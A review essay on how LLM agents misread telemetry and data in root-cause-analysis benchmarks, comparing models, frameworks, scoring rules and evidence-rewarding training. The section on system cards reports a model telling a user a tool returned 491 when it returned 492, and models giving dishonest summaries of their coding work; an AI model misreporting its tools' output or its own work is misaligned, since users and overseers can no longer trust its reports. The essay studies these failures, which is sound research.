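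Mistakes with evidence may be about as common in successful runs as in failed ones. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) compared 3,211 debates that ended in a wrong answer with 500 that ended in a right one. In these debates, several models answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. Errors in using tools or evidence appeared in 38% of the failed debates and 39% of the successful ones. Of the successful debates, 91.2% contained at least one error of some kind.

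Failed and successful debates differed much more in whether the models corrected their mistakes. Models held on to a wrong framing of the question in 60% of failed debates and 8% of successful ones, and they agreed too early in 71% and 20%, respectively. Some of this difference follows from the definition of failure, since a debate that ends with a wrong answer must contain an uncorrected mistake. The evidence category is broad and includes ignoring a tool's result. Most of the questions resembled exam questions more than data analysis.

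Still, the comparison suggests that misreadings that reach the agent's conclusion could matter more than those it corrects along the way, and the 71% figure does not separate the two. Pitre and colleagues also found that early agreement made models more likely to ignore later evidence. After agreeing too soon, the models ignored a tool's result in 11.6% of debates, nearly three times the rate in comparable debates without early agreement.

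### The tasks most prone to misreading

Agents seem to misread data most often when they have to explain it and several explanations are plausible. The best evidence comes from Kosmos, because the same system produced both the analyses and the less reliable interpretations. Similarly, Riddell and colleagues' agents seldom got their arithmetic wrong but often claimed causes that the alerts did not support.

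The results from *DSAEval* point weakly in the same direction. The judges cited poor interpretation of results or charts most often for clustering (50.0% of imperfect runs), in which the agent sorts data into unlabeled groups and usually has to work out what each group represents. The rate was about 44% for time series and for general data analysis, 33.1% for image recognition, and 31.5% for language processing. The image and language rates may be lower because those tasks often fail before there are any results to interpret.

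Root-cause analysis is especially hard because most of the anomalies an agent sees are side effects. The 71% rate for cloud failures is therefore probably higher than the rate for data analysis in general, and it would be a poor estimate for an agent that counts contracts in a database.

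## Where the error arises between the data and the conclusion

An agent can go wrong at several points between retrieving data and stating a conclusion. The system must convert the numbers to text, and the model must notice which ones matter, weigh them against its expectations and choose between competing explanations. If the framework has several roles, one role must also summarise its results for another. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 test most of these steps separately, though usually on simpler tasks than diagnosing a cloud failure. In root-cause analysis itself, most errors seem to occur late, when the agent chooses between explanations, but in some of those cases the data may not have clearly favoured one explanation.

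### Numbers as text

A language model reads text as tokens, which can be whole words or fragments. According to *Towards Interpretable Time Series Foundation Models* (2025), most tokenizers (the programs that split the text) suit ordinary language better than numbers, and often split decimals and long integers inconsistently. Two similar values can therefore become quite different token sequences. To avoid this, the paper rescales every value to an integer from 00 to 99 and gives each digit its own token. *Prompting Underestimates LLM Capability for Time Series Classification* (2026) also writes numbers digit by digit for the same reason.

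*KairosVL* (2026) tests commercial models on the same measurements presented as text and as a picture of the curve. The models were consistently more accurate with the picture. With text, they often copied long stretches of data into their reasoning and reached answers in more complicated ways. The comparison shows that format matters, but it can't separate the effect of tokenization from that of length, since the picture took only about 1,500 tokens and the text took far more.

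*Beyond Tokenization* (2026) goes further and concludes that the main bottleneck for general models on such data is representation, not reasoning. It compares DeepSeek-V3.2, which read the numbers as text, with a far smaller model that processes numbers directly. When filling gaps in a series, the small model had about a quarter of DeepSeek's error, but its forecasting error was only 4% lower. The small model had also been trained for these tasks and DeepSeek had not, so the difference may have little to do with representation.

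Having the numbers as text is still better than not having them. In an example from *CaTS-Bench* (2025), a model was given a chart of an index and the underlying figures. It wrote that the index had "increased steadily", although the index dipped in 2014 and fell after 2017. It gave the correct peak value, 102.48, but put it in 2018 instead of 2017. When the researchers gave the model only the chart, it made up values.

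Tokenization probably matters less in the OpenRCA agent, because code does the arithmetic and the controller reads a summary. None of these experiments traces a wrong diagnosis to how a tokenizer split a number, so that link remains conjecture.

### Reading only part of a long result

*AgentGym2* (Xi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared how often agents succeeded when they were given the important information directly and when they had to find it in files among irrelevant content. GPT-5 succeeded in 61.7% of attempts when given the information and 49.6% when it had to search the files. Gemini 2.5 Pro's success rate fell from 33.3% to 18.7%. These drops combine two errors, because an agent may never open the right file or may open it and overlook the relevant line.

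In the closest experiment from root-cause analysis, Riddell and colleagues withheld the alerts from request traces, and accuracy usually rose. They say these alerts were so numerous that they obscured rarer, more important signals. But shorter input isn't always better, since withholding the alerts from metrics instead typically made models 7 to 15 percentage points worse at naming the faulty component.

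### Expectations from training

A model that has learned how processors, databases or soils usually behave may expect certain values and give too little weight to the ones it sees. *Variable names provide priors* (2026) isolates this effect by changing only the names of the variables. Models predicted numbers from a few examples, some of which contradicted what the names suggested. Five contradicting examples shifted the predictions only as far when the names were visible as about 2.4 did when the names were hidden.

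The paper also estimates how much of each prediction came from prior knowledge rather than the examples. The overall share was 43%, but it ranged from 4% for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 81% for Gemini 3 Flash. In a task about the shear strength of soil it was 100%, so the predictions followed the names even when all five examples contradicted them.

Models can also override stated facts. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026), models had to turn data into sentences without changing any value. When the data dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, Llama 4 Scout wrote 1620, the true year. Small and medium-sized models added unsupported information about twice as often with counterfactual or fictional data as with true data. However, they did so most often with fictional data, which contradict nothing the model remembers, so unfamiliarity may matter as much as disbelief.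 Large models showed little difference.

*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) found the opposite error, with models reacting too strongly to new data. Its test relies on the fact that a rational agent can't predict which way its own beliefs will move. If it expects to be more confident tomorrow, it should already be more confident today. Every model failed this test on every dataset. Their beliefs moved most when the first results arrived, and later changes were more reasonable.

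Models can evidently err in either direction, depending on the model and the task. None of these experiments used telemetry. A direct test would be to replace names such as "processor load" with neutral labels and check whether the diagnoses change. Until someone runs that test, Kim and colleagues' suggestion that "generative bias" is a cause of misreading remains a plausible guess.

### The largest or earliest anomaly

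One fault can produce anomalies in many components, so an agent needs a way to choose between them. Choosing the component with the largest anomaly works badly on OpenRCA. In *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?*, Gopal and Krishnan ranked the components in 70 Market cases by their largest deviation, without using a language model. The right component was among the top three in only 14.3% of cases, which is close to chance. Restricting the ranking to the right type of metrics raised this to 64.3%, but that requires knowing part of the answer.

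An agent that relied on the size of anomalies would therefore often be wrong. Agents often blame a component with a larger anomaly than the true cause, but this doesn't prove that they chose it because its anomaly was larger. Testing this would require enlarging one component's anomaly, leaving everything else unchanged, and checking whether the agent switched its answer to that component.

The evidence about preferring the earliest anomaly is better. Gopal and Krishnan deleted from their agent's prompt a single instruction to prefer the earliest anomaly, and the median error in the agent's start times fell from 700 seconds to 34. At least in that agent, much of the problem came from the prompt. The researchers suspect that the rule fails because the first readings in a window are often left over from an earlier fault, but they have not tested this.

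### Holding on to an early hypothesis

Once an agent has a hypothesis, it may interpret later results to fit it. Riddell and colleagues found that runs which fixed on one hypothesis too early were less often right, which is consistent with this, though hindsight may have influenced those labels too.

Other evidence is mixed. In some of the runs that *Cloud-OpsBench* examines, agents confirmed that a service's connections were normal but did not go on to check the gateway or the configuration. Xi and colleagues attribute 24.7% of failures in their complex tool-use tasks to confirmation bias, meaning that the model trusted its existing beliefs and did not look for a tool to check them. Many of these errors may therefore involve data that the agent never fetched. In the biochemical experiments, by contrast, models gave up their initial beliefs too easily.

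A clean test would give agents a false hypothesis and then show them all the same data. Brown and colleagues did something similar when they swayed AI judges with a false expert verdict. Nobody has yet shown the same effect in agents that diagnose failures.

Gopal and Krishnan's worked examples suggest a more specific mistake, in which the agent identifies the right component and then wrongly dismisses it. In three of their four detailed cases, the agent had listed the right component as a candidate, with the right start time. It was supposed to dismiss a candidate whose anomalies began later than the others' only if that candidate showed no independent sign of trouble, such as heavy processor use. In one case it applied this test correctly and found the cause. In the cartservice case described earlier, it decided there was no such sign, although it had just measured an enormous rise in the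 service's response time. In the third case, it skipped the test and dismissed the component because its anomalies began later.

### What a summary leaves out

That third case also shows how a summary can lose information. The true cause was heavy disk reading by a service called shippingservice. The telemetry recorded 8,338 read operations and 2,410 megabytes, but the agent wrote only "very large fs reads" in its notes (fs stands for file system). It included figures for another service, checkoutservice, which had 431 operations and 15.5 megabytes, and it blamed that service instead.

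Gopal and Krishnan argue that the agent could not compare the larger numbers with the smaller ones because it had recorded the larger ones only in words. This is plausible, but the agent's stated reason for dismissing shippingservice was timing, so it might have made the same mistake even if it had recorded the figures.

Kim and colleagues gave the controller the executor's code and complete output along with its summary, and gave the executor more of the controller's analysis. Communication failures fell by up to 15 percentage points. Those failures don't include misreading, so the result doesn't show how many misreadings a fuller report would prevent.

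A summary could also drop a warning that a result is uncertain. The chiller agent that reported anomalies after its detection tool had returned nothing may be an example. But no experiment here tested the effect of removing only the expressions of doubt from a summary, so this is also conjecture.

### Where EviRCA's diagnoses fail

EviRCA leaves the search for anomalies to ordinary code, so Wang and colleagues could check, for each failed incident, whether the code had shown the model the right component. The table gives their results for failures with a single fault. The examples show how each error might look in the docker_006 incident.

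| Point of failure | Share of failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The code never surfaced the true component | 22.5% | The model receives no evidence about docker_006 |
| The model chose a downstream component with a stronger anomaly | 35% | It blames a service that is slow only because of docker_006 |
| The model chose the wrong reason | 21% | It names docker_006 but blames the network |
| The model got the chain of cause and effect wrong | 14% | It decides that the database caused docker_006 to slow down |

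In about 70% of these failures, then, the evidence included the right component but the model drew the wrong conclusion. The four shares add up to 92.5%, and Wang and colleagues don't describe the rest. An agent that searches raw telemetry itself probably misses more evidence before this stage, given how often Kim and colleagues found incomplete exploration.

The pattern also varies between the three systems. On Telecom, 61% of failures were wrong choices between candidates, and the code had usually listed the right machine as a low-confidence lead. On Market, 41% of failures involved windows with more than one fault, which the table leaves out. In failed cases involving network faults, the code missed the true component 89.6% of the time on Market, compared with 8.5% on Bank and never on Telecom.

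Averages hide similar differences when researchers compare whole methods. *What a Pooled Leaderboard Does Not Say* (Hu, Liu and Fu, 2026) examined cases where one method led another overall on OpenRCA and two other benchmark families. Eight of these leads were smaller than their variation between systems, and six of those eight reversed on at least one system.

Wang and colleagues ran EviRCA with two models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.7-Plus. At least one model failed on 210 of the 335 incidents, and both failed on 177 of those (84%). If the models failed independently, the overlap would be about 40%. The researchers conclude that most of the remaining errors involve truly ambiguous evidence, such as signs that fit either network delay or lost packets.

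The fact that both models made the same mistake doesn't show that the data ruled out a better conclusion, though that is one possible explanation. Both models received the same evidence from the same code, so if the code missed a component or gave it too little prominence, both would be affected. They may also share a bias, such as treating the largest anomaly as the cause.

### Misreading or ambiguous data?

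Gopal and Krishnan try to separate these two possibilities with an evidence audit that works backwards from the correct answer. They gave the auditing model that answer, the agent's reasoning and every anomaly extracted for the true component, and let it search the logs and request traces. The model recorded Data Ambiguity only if it couldn't find the necessary signal anywhere, and a Reasoning Gap otherwise.

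The audit attributed nearly all mistakes to reasoning, but less so for the reason than for the other two elements:

| Element | Wrong answers | Reasoning Gap | Data Ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component | 37 | 36 | 1 |
| Reason | 54 | 46 | 8 |
| Start time | 39 | 38 | 1 |

In 69 of the 70 cases, the metrics of the true component showed at least one anomaly, and in 65 an anomaly occurred within a minute of the recorded start. But other components show anomalies too, so these figures don't measure how often the evidence distinguished the true component from the others.

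In one case, the recorded fault was that cartservice kept resending network packets. The service had 253 anomalous readings, but none measured resending. The metric that does measure it had crossed its threshold on a machine that wasn't hosting cartservice. An agent could see that something was wrong with cartservice but had no good way to tell why.

An auditor who knows the answer will also overstate how often agents misread data. Suppose two components look equally suspicious in every incident and one of them is the cause. Even an agent that read the data perfectly could only guess, and would be wrong half the time. After each wrong guess, the auditor would look for a path from the evidence to the true cause, find one because the true cause does look suspicious, and record a Reasoning Gap. The auditor would therefore attribute every error to reasoning, although better reasoning could not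 have prevented any of them.

The auditor knew the right answer and checked whether the evidence fit it, but the agent has to work out which answer the evidence favours. Gopal and Krishnan acknowledge this problem and treat their count of ambiguous cases as a minimum. The two engineers who checked a sample of the labels also knew the answers, so their agreement with the auditor doesn't solve it. A better test would be to give engineers the evidence without the answer and measure how often they find the cause.

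Successful diagnoses give a firmer limit, because the systems that made them weren't given the answer. In 158 of the 335 OpenRCA incidents, at least one of Wang and colleagues' two models found the right answer. Some of these were probably lucky guesses, especially where the question asked for only one element. Still, the data seem sufficient to determine the answer in nearly half of the incidents, whereas only 7.5% of the runs that Kim and colleagues studied were fully correct. Many of those failures must have been avoidable with better reading or a better search. The other 177 incidents may be ambiguous, or may have been too hard for both models.

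Deliberately introducing the faults in a benchmark leaves less doubt about the correct answers. *DataTrace* introduced known faults into working data pipelines and kept a case only if the symptom was reproducible and the cause could be found. In one case, a shifted date made a pipeline use the previous day's exchange rates, so a dashboard showed revenue of $124 million instead of $127 million. The case also included a deliberately misleading report that blamed the dashboard. Across all cases, seven proprietary models found the right cause 48% of the time on average. Ambiguous data can't easily explain so many failures, though some of the models may never have looked where the fault was.

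### Doubts about OpenRCA's answers

The sharpest criticism of OpenRCA's answers comes from a company with a commercial interest in the matter. Traversal sells a rival approach to root-cause analysis, and Traversal's *OpenRCA Isn’t Root Cause Analysis* ends by promoting it. The article describes three Bank incidents in which, according to the company, nobody could reliably infer the recorded cause from the telemetry:

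- The recorded cause is high memory use in the database Mysql02, but its memory use was about 98% before, during and after the fault.
- The recorded cause is a full disk on apache01, but 13 components showed anomalies and many had more than apache01 did. Bank has only 14 candidate components.
- The recorded cause is high processor load on IG01, but IG02 behaved almost identically, and IG01 actually responded faster during the incident.

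If these descriptions are accurate, a careful agent could easily get all three incidents wrong. But the company chose the examples and doesn't estimate how common such cases are. Its account also conflicts with the engineers' check that Xu and colleagues describe. That check started from the recorded cause, however, so both could be partly right.

Gopal and Krishnan, who have no product to sell in their paper, checked 70 Market cases and found less dramatic problems. Besides the overlapping faults described earlier, they found that in all 25 cases where the fault is attributed to a whole service, the recorded reason applies to a single container (an isolated unit in which a program runs). An agent could correctly identify trouble in one container and lose the point for not naming the service. Every fault also began between two of the once-a-minute readings, though the benchmark's one-minute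 tolerance largely makes up for this. They checked only how the labels and windows were arranged, not whether the recorded causes were true.

### Why agents answer anyway

An agent could say when the data don't establish the cause, but Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that the usual way of scoring models discourages this. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess that has probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ points on average, while admitting doubt earns none, so a model should always guess to maximize its score. Developers who train and select models for high scores will therefore tend to get models that guess when they are unsure.

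Their remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers. If a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points, then guessing has an expected score of

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$. With $t = 0.75$, for example, a wrong answer costs three points, and a model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure.

OpenRCA's scoring rules fit this account well because they reward guessing. When a question asks only for the faulty component and two look equally suspicious, naming either one earns half a point on average. Answering that the data do not settle which one is at fault earns nothing, even when that is the most accurate reading. Scoring only the answer also rewards guesses in *DataTrace*, where on average 18% of a model's correct diagnoses lacked sufficient evidence.

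Some scoring methods give wrong answers high scores. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026) tests whether models can work out the cause of an incident from written reports, which often contain too little information. In one case, a model blamed a failed file upload on a problem with a "backend service, API, or database", when the real cause was a change to a load balancer, which distributes traffic between servers. The answer still scored well on measures of word overlap because it described the symptom in much the same words as the reference answer.

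Agents can also report problems that don't exist. *Causely* (2026), a vendor's study of its own product, reports that an agent working from raw telemetry claimed an incident in a healthy system. The error disappeared when the product returned an explicit "no active root cause" result. This fits the incentive account, but the product also gave the agent the right answer, which would have helped whatever caused the error.

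The incentive account is still partly conjecture as an explanation for misreading. Kalai and colleagues mainly consider questions that models answer from memory, and their argument best explains why an agent commits to a final answer. It doesn't directly explain why the agent misdescribes a measurement at an intermediate step, which OpenRCA doesn't score. Training that rewards confident conclusions might also encourage confident interpretations along the way, but the OpenRCA studies have not tested this by giving agents credit for reporting that the evidence is inconclusive.

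## Whether stronger or differently trained models misread less

If training rewards models for committing to an answer, better models or different training might reduce misreading without any change to the framework. Kim and colleagues instead call the framework the primary bottleneck, because five models that differed in provider, capability and price all misread data at similarly high rates within the same framework.

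### Five models in one framework

Besides sharing a framework, the five models are all reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering. They were also tested on the same incidents with the same labeller. If language models in general tend to misread telemetry, these five would do so in any framework.

Separating the two explanations would require counting the same models' misreadings in a second framework. Kim and colleagues changed parts of their framework but don't report misreading rates afterwards, and the only remedy they tested against misreading was a different prompt. Riddell and colleagues' models made nearly as many types of reasoning error without the ReAct loop as with it, which suggests that at least some of these errors come from the models.

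The differences between the five models also weakly support this. More accurate models misread less, except that GPT-5 mini and GPT-OSS 120B are in reverse order, which gives a rank correlation of 0.9 between accuracy and freedom from misreading. But ten of the 120 possible orderings of five models match or reverse the accuracy ranking at least this closely, so chance alone would produce such a result about 8% of the time. A labeller influenced by hindsight could also produce it.

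The ranking also depends on counting misread runs rather than misread steps, which puts models that take many steps at a disadvantage. Kim and colleagues' figures suggest that GPT-5 mini took about 16 steps per run, Claude Sonnet 4 about 15, Gemini 2.5 Pro about 9, GPT-OSS 120B about 7 and Solar Pro 2 between 5 and 6. If each model's risk of misreading were the same at every step and independent between steps, GPT-5 mini would have misread something in about 7% of its steps and Solar Pro 2 in about 21%. Claude Sonnet 4, the worst of the five per run, would be the second best per step, and the rank correlation with accuracy would drop to 0.2.

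These estimates are rough because they assume that the step counts cover the same 41 Bank incidents for every model. Still, the models could easily differ threefold despite their similar rates per run.

### Varying the model and the framework

In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) tested three models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS 120B) in two frameworks, with more than 25,000 runs across eight scientific domains. Some tasks follow a known procedure, such as setting up a molecular simulation. Others require the agent to form and test hypotheses. In one of these, the agent adds reagents to a simulated solution and uses the resulting colour changes and precipitates to work out which metal ions it contains.

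To find out what determined success, the researchers first gave the models separate tests of knowledge and reasoning for each domain. They estimated ability from the answers using item response theory, a method from educational testing. The probability that model $j$ answers question $i$ correctly is

$$P(Y_{ij}=1)=\sigma\big(a_i(\theta_j-b_i)\big),$$

where $\theta_j$ is the model's ability, $b_i$ is the question's difficulty and $a_i$ is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability. A second statistical model then predicted success in the agent runs from these abilities, the domain, the breadth of the task, the framework and the level of detail in the tool descriptions.

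Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the variance that this second model explained, and the combination of domain and breadth for 30.1%. The framework accounted for 1.5% and the tool descriptions for 0.1%. Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that the base model determines performance and the framework barely matters, which is nearly the opposite of Kim and colleagues' conclusion.

But the two frameworks, ReAct and a structured tool-calling interface, differ only in how the agent expresses its actions, and a factor that varies little can explain little of the variance. Neither framework divides the work between roles, prepares the evidence with ordinary code or includes a verifier, so the 1.5% is weak evidence of what a framework with any of those features could achieve. Testing three models of similar strength in two very different frameworks might well have given the opposite result.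 The 41.4% doesn't isolate the model's effect either, because each model has a separate ability score for each domain.

Other studies have found large differences between frameworks running the same model. *DataTrace* tested GPT-4o mini in three published agent frameworks on database faults in which two tables were joined on the wrong column. The model found the cause in 43% of cases in one framework, 10% in another and none in the third, which was built for writing database queries. When the source data had missing values, it never found the cause in any framework.

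The gaps can be smaller with stronger models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that GPT-5.2-Codex scored 57.5% on a set of command-line tasks in one framework and 64.7% in another. But in *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?*, GPT-5.2 solved between 14% and 42% of the same 78 Market cases, depending on the rules and procedure in its prompt. All these figures measure accuracy, so they don't show how much the framework affects misreading.

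### How the models used evidence

Ríos-García and colleagues also studied how the agents reasoned. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to label the steps in a sample of run records as forming a hypothesis, gathering evidence, testing, judging, updating a belief or committing to a conclusion, and to mark which steps depended on which. They then searched the labelled steps and their dependencies for patterns of good and bad reasoning.

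| Pattern | Share of run records |
|---|---|
| Never updates a belief | 71% |
| Gathers a result and carries on without using it | 68% |
| States a hypothesis but never tests it | 53% |
| Revises a belief after evidence against it | 26% |
| Tests one hypothesis in several independent ways | 7% |

Ignoring a result is not quite the same as misreading it, and it may do no harm. Agents ignored evidence most often in procedural tasks (82% of records), where many tool outputs probably need no response, and least often in tasks that required hypotheses (60%). Never updating a belief is also harmless if the first belief was right. But agents on the hypothesis tasks had to learn from their results to succeed, and most ignored at least one.

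The labels seem more reliable than the misreading labels. On 25 records, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with human annotators 95.7% of the time, while the humans agreed with each other 92.6% of the time. However, some of the runs it labelled were its own.

Ríos-García and colleagues write that these patterns persist in both frameworks. But they labelled only ReAct runs, because those contain written reasoning. This part of their evidence therefore has the same weakness as Kim and colleagues' argument, because the framework never changed in either.

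Ríos-García and colleagues found that stronger models recalled more relevant knowledge, carried out procedures more accurately and stated more hypotheses, but connected their steps in much the same way as weaker ones. A model can apparently become more successful without becoming much better at learning from its results. The researchers conclude that training has to target reasoning itself, though they did not train a model to test this.

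### What newer models score

The models in both studies are old by now. Newer ones do far better in the original OpenRCA framework:

| Model | Fully correct | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.9% | Kim and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12.9% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.2 | 22.1% | *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26.9% | Anthropic |
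| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.9% | Anthropic |

The figure for GPT-5.2, 74 of 335 incidents, combines its results on the three systems. Anthropic ran its models in Xu and colleagues' framework and averaged three runs. Claude Opus 4.6 still scored zero on 136 incidents, down from 163 for Claude Opus 4.5.

The highest score in the table is nine times the lowest, although every model used the same framework, so the framework seems unlikely to be the primary bottleneck, at least for accuracy. Some of the gain may come from reasoning effort, since Anthropic generally tested Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest level. Some could also come from models having seen the answers in training, because OpenRCA has been public since 2025 and Anthropic warns that benchmark answers can end up in training data despite its efforts to remove them.

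A newer benchmark, Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026), reduces that risk because 19 of its 59 tasks are unpublished. Each task is a recorded incident in Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. Every model works in the same framework, uses a command line to search the files, and submits a list of the components responsible. In one example, users couldn't reach a shop's website, and the correct answer was a network rule that blocked all of the site's ports.

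The scoring penalises taking symptoms for causes. An agent that misses any root cause scores zero. Otherwise its score is its precision,

$$\frac{\text{true causes named}}{\text{all components named}},$$

so an agent that names the one true cause and one of its symptoms scores a half. Longer investigations did not produce better scores. GPT-5.5 took an average of 31 turns and scored 46%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview took 83 turns and scored 30%. Artificial Analysis and IBM explain that models which investigate too much tend to add symptoms to their lists, or the mechanism that the testers used to inject the fault. The second of these is a questionable mistake, because an agent that finds the injected mechanism has arguably read the data very well.

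When Artificial Analysis launched its *ITBench-AA Benchmark* leaderboard in May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 led with 47%. GPT-5.6 Sol now leads with 56.2%, followed by Step 5 Preview with 55.6% and Gemini 3.8 Flash with 52.5%. Progress has been slower than on OpenRCA. GPT-6 Astra is newer than GPT-5.6 Sol and takes the fewest turns of any model (12.9), but it isn't in the top three, so the newest model is not always the best at diagnosis.

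### Why a higher score may not mean better reading

A model's accuracy can rise even if it misreads data just as often. Claude Sonnet 4 had faulty code in about two-thirds of its OpenRCA runs, so a successor could gain a lot just by writing working code. It might also search more widely or make better guesses. Nobody has published misreading rates for Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2 on OpenRCA that would separate these explanations.

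*DataTrace* comes closer by scoring the answer and the evidence separately. For each injected fault, it records a path of objects (tables, columns and so on) that lead from the cause to the symptom. An agent's evidence recall is the share of that path it inspected:

$$\mathrm{ER}=\frac{|\,\text{objects inspected}\cap\text{objects on the path}\,|}{|\,\text{objects on the path}\,|}.$$

A correct answer counts as unsupported if recall is below one half. In the outdated exchange rates case, the path has three objects, so an agent that names the right table after inspecting only one of them has made what *DataTrace* calls a lucky guess.

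Seven models each attempted 64 tasks twice:

| Model | Correct | Correct but unsupported (share of all runs) | Unsupported share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.8% | 10.2% | 14.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 64.1% | 10.9% | 17.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 63.3% | 10.9% | 17.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | 49.2% | 9.4% | 19.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 41.4% | 7.0% | 17.0% |
| Grok 4.5 | 30.5% | 7.0% | 23.1% |
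| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19.5% | 3.1% | 16.0% |

The best model was right three and a half times as often as the worst, but the share of its correct answers that were unsupported was almost the same. The stronger models gave more unsupported correct answers in total because they gave more correct answers overall. The shares are imprecise, especially for Gemini 3.5 Flash, which had only 25 correct answers, 4 of them unsupported. They are consistent with a moderate improvement as models get stronger, but not with a dramatic one.

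All 75 unsupported answers came from cases with an explicit error, such as a failed build, where the message can reveal the cause. When a figure was wrong without any error message, all 105 correct diagnoses had enough evidence. In a pilot test with renamed columns, GPT-5 found the cause every time, but 92% of its answers were unsupported because the error message named the column. Replacing the message with a vague one reduced both accuracy and lucky guesses.

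Some of these answers were probably sound. An engineer who reads an error message that names the broken column may not need to look at anything else. *DataTrace* also accepts only one path per fault, and in 7 of the 64 tasks an agent could follow a reasonable shortest route and still fall below the threshold. Evidence recall, like the similar measure in *Cloud-OpsBench*, covers what an agent opened, not whether the agent understood it.

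Requiring repeated success is another way to discount luck. Artificial Analysis has an 80-question data-analysis benchmark that counts a question as solved only if the model answers it correctly in all five attempts. A guess with an even chance of being right would pass about 3% of the time. Ríos-García and colleagues found that the scientific agents' probability of identifying molecules and ions correctly every time fell below 5% within four to six attempts. But repetition doesn't expose shortcuts that always work, such as reading the broken column's name from an error message.

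Results from legal work most clearly suggest that one current model can be more accurate than another but less faithful to its sources. In Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, agents write legal documents from a set of source files. A panel of three AI judges scores each document against a list of criteria and checks it for claims that the files don't support. Muse Spark 1.3 met 96.0% of the criteria but made an average of 1.68 seriously misleading unsupported claims per task. GPT-6.2 Astra met 93.8% and averaged only 0.06 such claims, while Claude Fable 5.2 met 91.0% and averaged 0.75.

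Among the 15 highest-ranked entries, all eight from OpenAI have at most 0.09 of these claims per task, while the other seven all have at least 0.36. This gap suggests that something in how OpenAI builds its models makes them more faithful to their sources, and that other developers could reduce such errors too. It could also reflect style, since a longer document has more room for mistakes. The count includes invented claims as well as misread ones, and reading contracts is a different skill from interpreting processor loads.

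### Misreporting in system cards

The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's report on how it tested the model, contains one direct investigation of the model misrepresenting data it had just received. In automated tests, Anthropic found that when a tool returned a surprising or wrong result, the model would sometimes report the result it expected instead. In one example, the correct answer to a maths problem was 491 and the tool returned 492, but the model told the user that the tool had returned 491.

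Anthropic traced the cause with an attribution graph, a map of which internal features of a model influence its output. One mechanism used the tool's result and pushed the output towards 492. A competing mechanism used an answer the model had worked out while reading the question, before it called the tool, and this determined what the model reported. Features associated with deception became active only after the model had written the wrong report. Anthropic concludes that the model did not set out to deceive, but recognised afterwards that its statement was misleading.

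Here the model's own answer was correct, so it gave the right number even though it misreported the data. The same competition between expectation and data could do more harm when the expectation is wrong and the data are right. For example, a controller that expects a database fault might describe healthy figures as signs of one. Anthropic doesn't show that this happens with telemetry or say how often the model misreports its tools' output. But the example shows that this kind of error can arise inside the base model. Dividing roles differently in the framework would not remove the competition, although the framework could catch the mismatch by comparing the report with the tool's output.

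Later cards suggest that models have become more honest about their inputs and their own work. Anthropic says hallucination in Claude Sonnet 5 is "markedly improved" over Claude Sonnet 4.6. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic's audits track "input hallucination" separately and that Mythos Preview did better than any earlier Claude model on nearly every measure of honesty.

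The largest reported change is in how honestly models summarize their coding work. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a consultancy's reading of Anthropic's card, gives the rate of dishonest summaries as 4.6% for Claude Fable 5 and 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. This is encouraging, since an agent that misreports its results will mislead the user even if it read them correctly. But an honest summary can still contain a misreading, and a test of honesty might not count it.

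Such figures can also be hard for outsiders to interpret. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) quotes two Stanford researchers who say that the card for GPT-6 Astra does not always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations.

### Training a model to use evidence

If capability alone doesn't make models rely on evidence, developers could reward them directly for relying on it. The usual reward for correct answers can't do this, because a lucky guess gets the same reward as a careful investigation. *DataTrace* tests direct rewards for using evidence by training an open 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the paper's own tasks.

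The most successful method was group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model attempts the same task several times, and training makes it more likely to repeat what it did in the attempts that scored above the group's average. The score here included evidence recall for correct answers, so an attempt that inspected the evidence and found the right cause scored higher than one that found the cause without inspecting the evidence.

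*DataTrace* compared this with two offline methods, which train on a fixed collection of earlier runs and don't let the model make new attempts as it learns. In one, the model imitated reference investigations. In the other, it learned from earlier runs weighted by their reward. The results are for about 500 tasks that the researchers had kept out of training:

| Training | Correct | Unsupported share of correct answers |
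|---|---|---|
| None | 29.2% | 16.3% |
| Imitating reference investigations | 17.1% | 52.1% |
| Learning from reward-weighted runs | 22.7% | 46.5% |
| GRPO with a reward for evidence | 36.7% | 5.4% |

After two rounds of GRPO, the model correctly identified about 184 causes, up from about 146, and the number it identified without supporting evidence fell from about 24 to 10. Changes this large are unlikely to be due to chance if the tasks are independent, and they show that rewarding evidence doesn't have to reduce accuracy.

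Both offline methods made the model worse. *DataTrace* attributes this to correct answers getting the same label whether or not the investigation supports them. That explanation fits the reward-weighted runs better than the reference investigations, which do include the evidence. The model trained to imitate those investigations inspected only 7% of the relevant objects, compared with 82% before training, so it may have learned to state conclusions without investigating. The published figures for this model also contradict each other, because they show unsupported correct answers in 20.0% of all runs but correct answers of any kind in a smaller share.

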